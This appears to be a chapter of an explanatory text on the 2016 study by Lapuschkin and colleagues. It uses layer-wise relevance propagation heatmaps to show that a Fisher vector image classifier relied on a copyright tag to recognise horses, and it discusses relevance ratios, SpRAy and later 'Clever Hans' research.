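In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues tried to find out what an image classifier normally relies on by tracing its score back to the pixels that produced it. An adversarial attack can make a classifier fail without revealing this. They presented the paper at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in 2016. The preprint, dated 1 December 2015, gives Lapuschkin's name as Sebastian Bach.

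The researchers wanted to know how much classifiers use context, meaning the parts of a picture outside the object. They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design, with a deep neural network on a 2007 dataset from the PASCAL VOC challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The dataset has 9,963 photographs and 20 classes, such as "horse", "boat" and "sofa". A photograph can belong to more than one class.

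### How a Fisher vector classifier works

A Fisher vector classifier summarises small patches of a picture statistically and scores the summary with a linear model. The version in this study worked in four steps:

1. Describe each of tens of thousands of overlapping patches with 128 numbers, then compress these to 80.
2. Compare each patch with 256 typical patches, or prototypes, computed from the training pictures.
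3. For each prototype, record how strongly the picture's patches match it, how they differ from it on average, and how much they vary. Do this for the whole picture, for three strips of it and for its four quarters. Together these records make a list of about 330,000 numbers.
4. Rescale the numbers, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Each class has its own set of weights, and a high total for "horse" means that the picture probably contains one.

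In this procedure, lettering in a corner can raise the "horse" score as easily as a hoof can, as long as it appeared with the "horse" label in the training pictures. The 2019 paper *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* suggests that dividing the picture into areas makes reliance on such cues more likely. A cue that always appears in the same place affects the same few numbers, and the linear model can give those numbers large weights.

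### Passing the score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a classifier's score for one class. It divides the score among the inputs to the last step, then divides each share among the inputs to the step before, and continues back to the pixels. The result is a heatmap showing how much each pixel contributed to the score.

The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a unit in a neural network has a relevance of 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value. The first input gets 8 × 3/4 = 6 and the second gets 8 × 1/4 = 2, so the total is still 8. If every step preserves the total, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the classifier's score.

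The rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel out. If the inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, their sum is only 0.1, and the shares are 240 and −232. To prevent this, LRP can add a stabilising term, ε, to the size of the sum before dividing. With ε = 1, the shares become about 21.8 and −21.1. But the same term also reduces the shares in the first example to 8 × 3/5 = 4.8 and 8 × 1/5 = 1.6, which add up to 6.4 instead of the original 8.

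*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) notes that the rule preserves the total relevance only when ε is zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues set ε to 1 and to 100 for the Fisher model. For the deep network they also used a second rule, which distributes positive and negative contributions separately. Some differences between the two models' heatmaps could therefore come from the rules. The Fisher heatmaps are also blurrier because the last step spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

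LRP divides a picture's existing score among its pixels, whereas the gradient in the fast gradient sign method measures how changes to the picture would affect the score. Samek and colleagues illustrated the difference with a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A gradient heatmap can highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels could make more of the rooster visible. The LRP heatmap highlighted the rooster's red comb and wattle.

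### Horses, boats and sheep

The researchers measured each model by average precision. For the "horse" category, this is 100% if the model gives every picture of a horse a higher "horse" score than every other picture. The Fisher model got 80.45% and the network 81.60%, so they seemed about equally good at recognising horses.

For one photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher model's put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. When they removed the tag, the Fisher heatmap changed completely and the network's hardly changed. The average of many Fisher heatmaps for horse pictures also showed high relevance in that corner, so the first photograph was not an exception. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers and participants of the challenge had overlooked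 the tags for many years.

The network was less than 7 points ahead of the Fisher model on "boat". Its relevance was mostly on the boat, while the Fisher model's was mostly on the water below. A boat could count against the label "boat" in the Fisher model by blocking the view of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that the Fisher model would do much worse on boats out of the water. In 2019, they tried both models on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted toward "boat" in the network, but the Fisher model labeled the picture "airplane".

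The network had a much larger lead on "sheep", with 74.04% against 49.58%. In two example pictures, the Fisher model relied on the texture of the wool and, to a lesser extent, the grass, while the network relied on the sheep's outline. The researchers concluded that the network's ability to model the exact shape explained most of its lead, which is a lot to infer from heatmaps. The network also received smaller pictures, and it may have used outlines partly because wool is harder to make out at that size.

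Most boats in photographs from any source are on water, so water is a cue like tempo in ballroom music. The copyright tag is a cue only by coincidence, and only in one collection, like the microphone's hum in the birdsong example.

### Measuring the use of context

To compare classes, the researchers used the boxes that the dataset's makers had drawn around each object. They defined an outside-inside relevance ratio:

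μ = (average positive relevance of a pixel outside the box) / (average positive relevance of a pixel inside it)

A high ratio means the model relied heavily on context. The measure is approximate because a rectangular box around an object can also include background, such as the sky around an airplane taking off at an angle.

| Class | Average precision, Fisher | Average precision, network | Ratio, Fisher | Ratio, network |
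|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Person | 85.10% | 92.43% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.58 | 0.61 |

For the "boat" class, pixels outside the box had on average 8% more relevance than pixels inside it in the Fisher model. Over all 20 classes, the ratio of average relevance outside the box to average relevance inside it averages 0.43 for the Fisher model and 0.30 for the network.

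The Fisher model's ratio for "horse" is slightly below the model's average, so nobody looking only at the ratios would have suspected the tag. This is probably because the tag is small and most horse pictures don't have one. The ratio is better at detecting a cue that fills much of the background, such as water or sky.

The 2016 paper also miscalculates the Fisher model's mean score over the 20 classes. It gives 55.99%, but the individual scores average 59.99%, the figure in the 2019 paper. The network's scores average 71.76%, slightly less than the 72.12% given in both papers.

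### Did depth make the difference?

Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the Fisher model used context to make up for its lack of depth, while deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Their own ratios do not support the claim about deep networks, since the network's ratio was higher than the Fisher model's in 8 of the 20 classes, including "chair", "sofa" and "person". The 2019 paper attributed the high ratios for furniture to the fact that chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear in the same pictures, which makes it hard for either model to learn them separately.

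The models also differed in training data, not just depth. The Fisher model learned only from the 2007 training pictures. The network first learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on PASCAL pictures from 2012. If the tag was rarer in those pictures, it would have been less useful for classifying them. In 2019, the researchers gave ImageNet much of the credit. Its classes include zebras and sorrel horses, so the network could detect horse-like shapes before it was trained on any PASCAL pictures.

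A comparison between two networks provides better evidence for the effect of depth. GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, used less context on ImageNet pictures than an 8-layer network did, but the researchers cautioned that the two networks also had different types of layer.

Later work suggests that a deep network can still learn the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, another deep network, on the 2007 pictures. The tag had high relevance in the network's heatmap for a horse picture.

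ImageNet also contains watermarks. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affected many ImageNet classes, and that every network in the study was sensitive to them. Pretraining on ImageNet may have kept the 2016 network from relying on one copyright tag, but it can teach a network to respond to other watermarks. The study also found that leaving out the internal features most sensitive to watermarks reduced a fine-tuned network's reliance on watermarks without much loss of performance.

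### What a heatmap can't settle

A heatmap divides a classifier's score among the parts of a picture, but it does not directly show how the classifier would label the picture if one part were missing. Suppose a linear classifier labels a picture "horse" whenever the score is above 2. In one picture, a copyright tag contributes 3 points and a wooden hurdle contributes another 3. The heatmap will give the tag half the relevance, but without the tag the score would still be 3 and the label would still be "horse".

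A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but people have to work out what matters about them. If a corner is highlighted, the classifier could be relying on lettering, a dark patch of ground or the edge of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the copyright tag only when they inspected the corner closely.

To answer the charge that heatmaps are just suggestive pictures, supporters of LRP rank the parts of an image by relevance, replace them with random content in that order, and measure how quickly the classifier's score falls. If the heatmap is right about what matters, the score should fall quickly. For the Fisher model, the score fell faster when parts were replaced in LRP's order than in a random order. In *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Samek and Müller (2017) reported a comparison of this kind in which LRP scored 0.722, gradient heatmaps 0.691 and a random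 order 0.523 (higher is better).

These tests are good evidence that LRP heatmaps carry information about the classifier, but weaker evidence about any particular heatmap, because they average over many pictures. Another weakness is that random replacements, like Sturm's random collages of sample loops, can create inputs unlike any in the training data.

Bykov and colleagues warned that "blind belief in explanations" can lead to too much trust. They made many versions of a network by randomly switching off some of its units and produced a heatmap from each. On a photograph of a castle, the ordinary LRP heatmap gave some relevance to a lamppost, but many of the others did not. The parts that stayed relevant in at least 95% of versions were a better guide than ordinary LRP to which pixels affected the score.

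The copyright tag passed this stricter test. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) likewise found that 95% of the sampled heatmaps marked the tag as important for "horse". That is 95% of the sampled versions of one network, not of horse pictures, so it measures how stable the heatmap is across those versions. A stable heatmap can still highlight a cue that the network doesn't need.

### Adding and removing the tag

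The 2016 paper reported how the heatmaps changed without the tag, and that the Fisher model's predictions would get considerably worse. The 2019 paper tested this with edited pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture that the Fisher model had labeled correctly, the model no longer labeled it a horse. The network's answer stayed the same. They then made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher model labeled it "horse" only when they added the tag.

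The 2016 paper describes the Fisher heatmap as changing "completely", while the 2019 paper describes the hot spot disappearing and the rest staying the same. This difference matters little for the conclusion, because the classifier's changed answers are stronger evidence than either description. The result of adding the tag to the car is especially convincing, just as Pfungst's strongest evidence came from producing the horse's cue on purpose. However, the meadow may have contributed to the "horse" label, and the tag might not be enough to produce that label for every picture.

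The tag also cannot explain most of the model's success. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had one, so a classifier that detected only the tag would miss the rest. A fuller test would remove the tag from every test picture and measure how far average precision fell from 80.45%.

To find out what else the model used, the researchers introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones together, so that people can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For "horse", SpRAy found four groups:

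- a horse and its rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The Fisher model therefore did use horses in some pictures. SpRAy does not show which of these strategies are acceptable, so a person has to judge whether a rider or a hurdle is a fair clue.

SpRAy also found that the deep network relied on a questionable cue. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the edges. For airplanes, this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to use. Changing how the researchers filled the space strongly affected its output. They had missed the network's reliance on the borders when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The relevance ratio did not reveal it either, since the network's ratio for airplanes, 0.09, was its lowest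 for any class.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that in extreme cases, such as the copyright tag, an explanation can expose a classifier's misbehavior from a single test picture, which is an advantage over a test score. But people can also look at many heatmaps and miss the problem, as happened with the blue borders.

### How the finding got its name

The 2016 paper calls the tag an artefact and presents the horse pictures as evidence that test error can be a poor measure of a model's quality. It never mentions Clever Hans. Samek and colleagues didn't mention Hans either when they cited the paper in August 2017 to show that models with the same performance can use very different features. Samek and Müller put the horse pictures under the heading "Compare Classifiers" in their 2017 tutorial.

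By 2019 the group had adopted the name "Clever Hans". *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* used it for a model that relies on a spurious correlation, or confound. In the talk *Meta-Explanations, Interpretable Clustering & Other Recent Developments*, Samek (2019) showed the PASCAL horse pictures again, this time under the heading "Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors".

*Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared working out a machine's strategy with inferring people's intentions from their gaze. It cited both the 2019 paper and Sturm's 2014 article on "horses" in music software, bringing together two lines of research that had arrived at the Clever Hans comparison in different ways.

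"Clever Hans" has since become one of several names for the same family of problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses these names together and describes LRP heatmaps as a way to reveal such problems.
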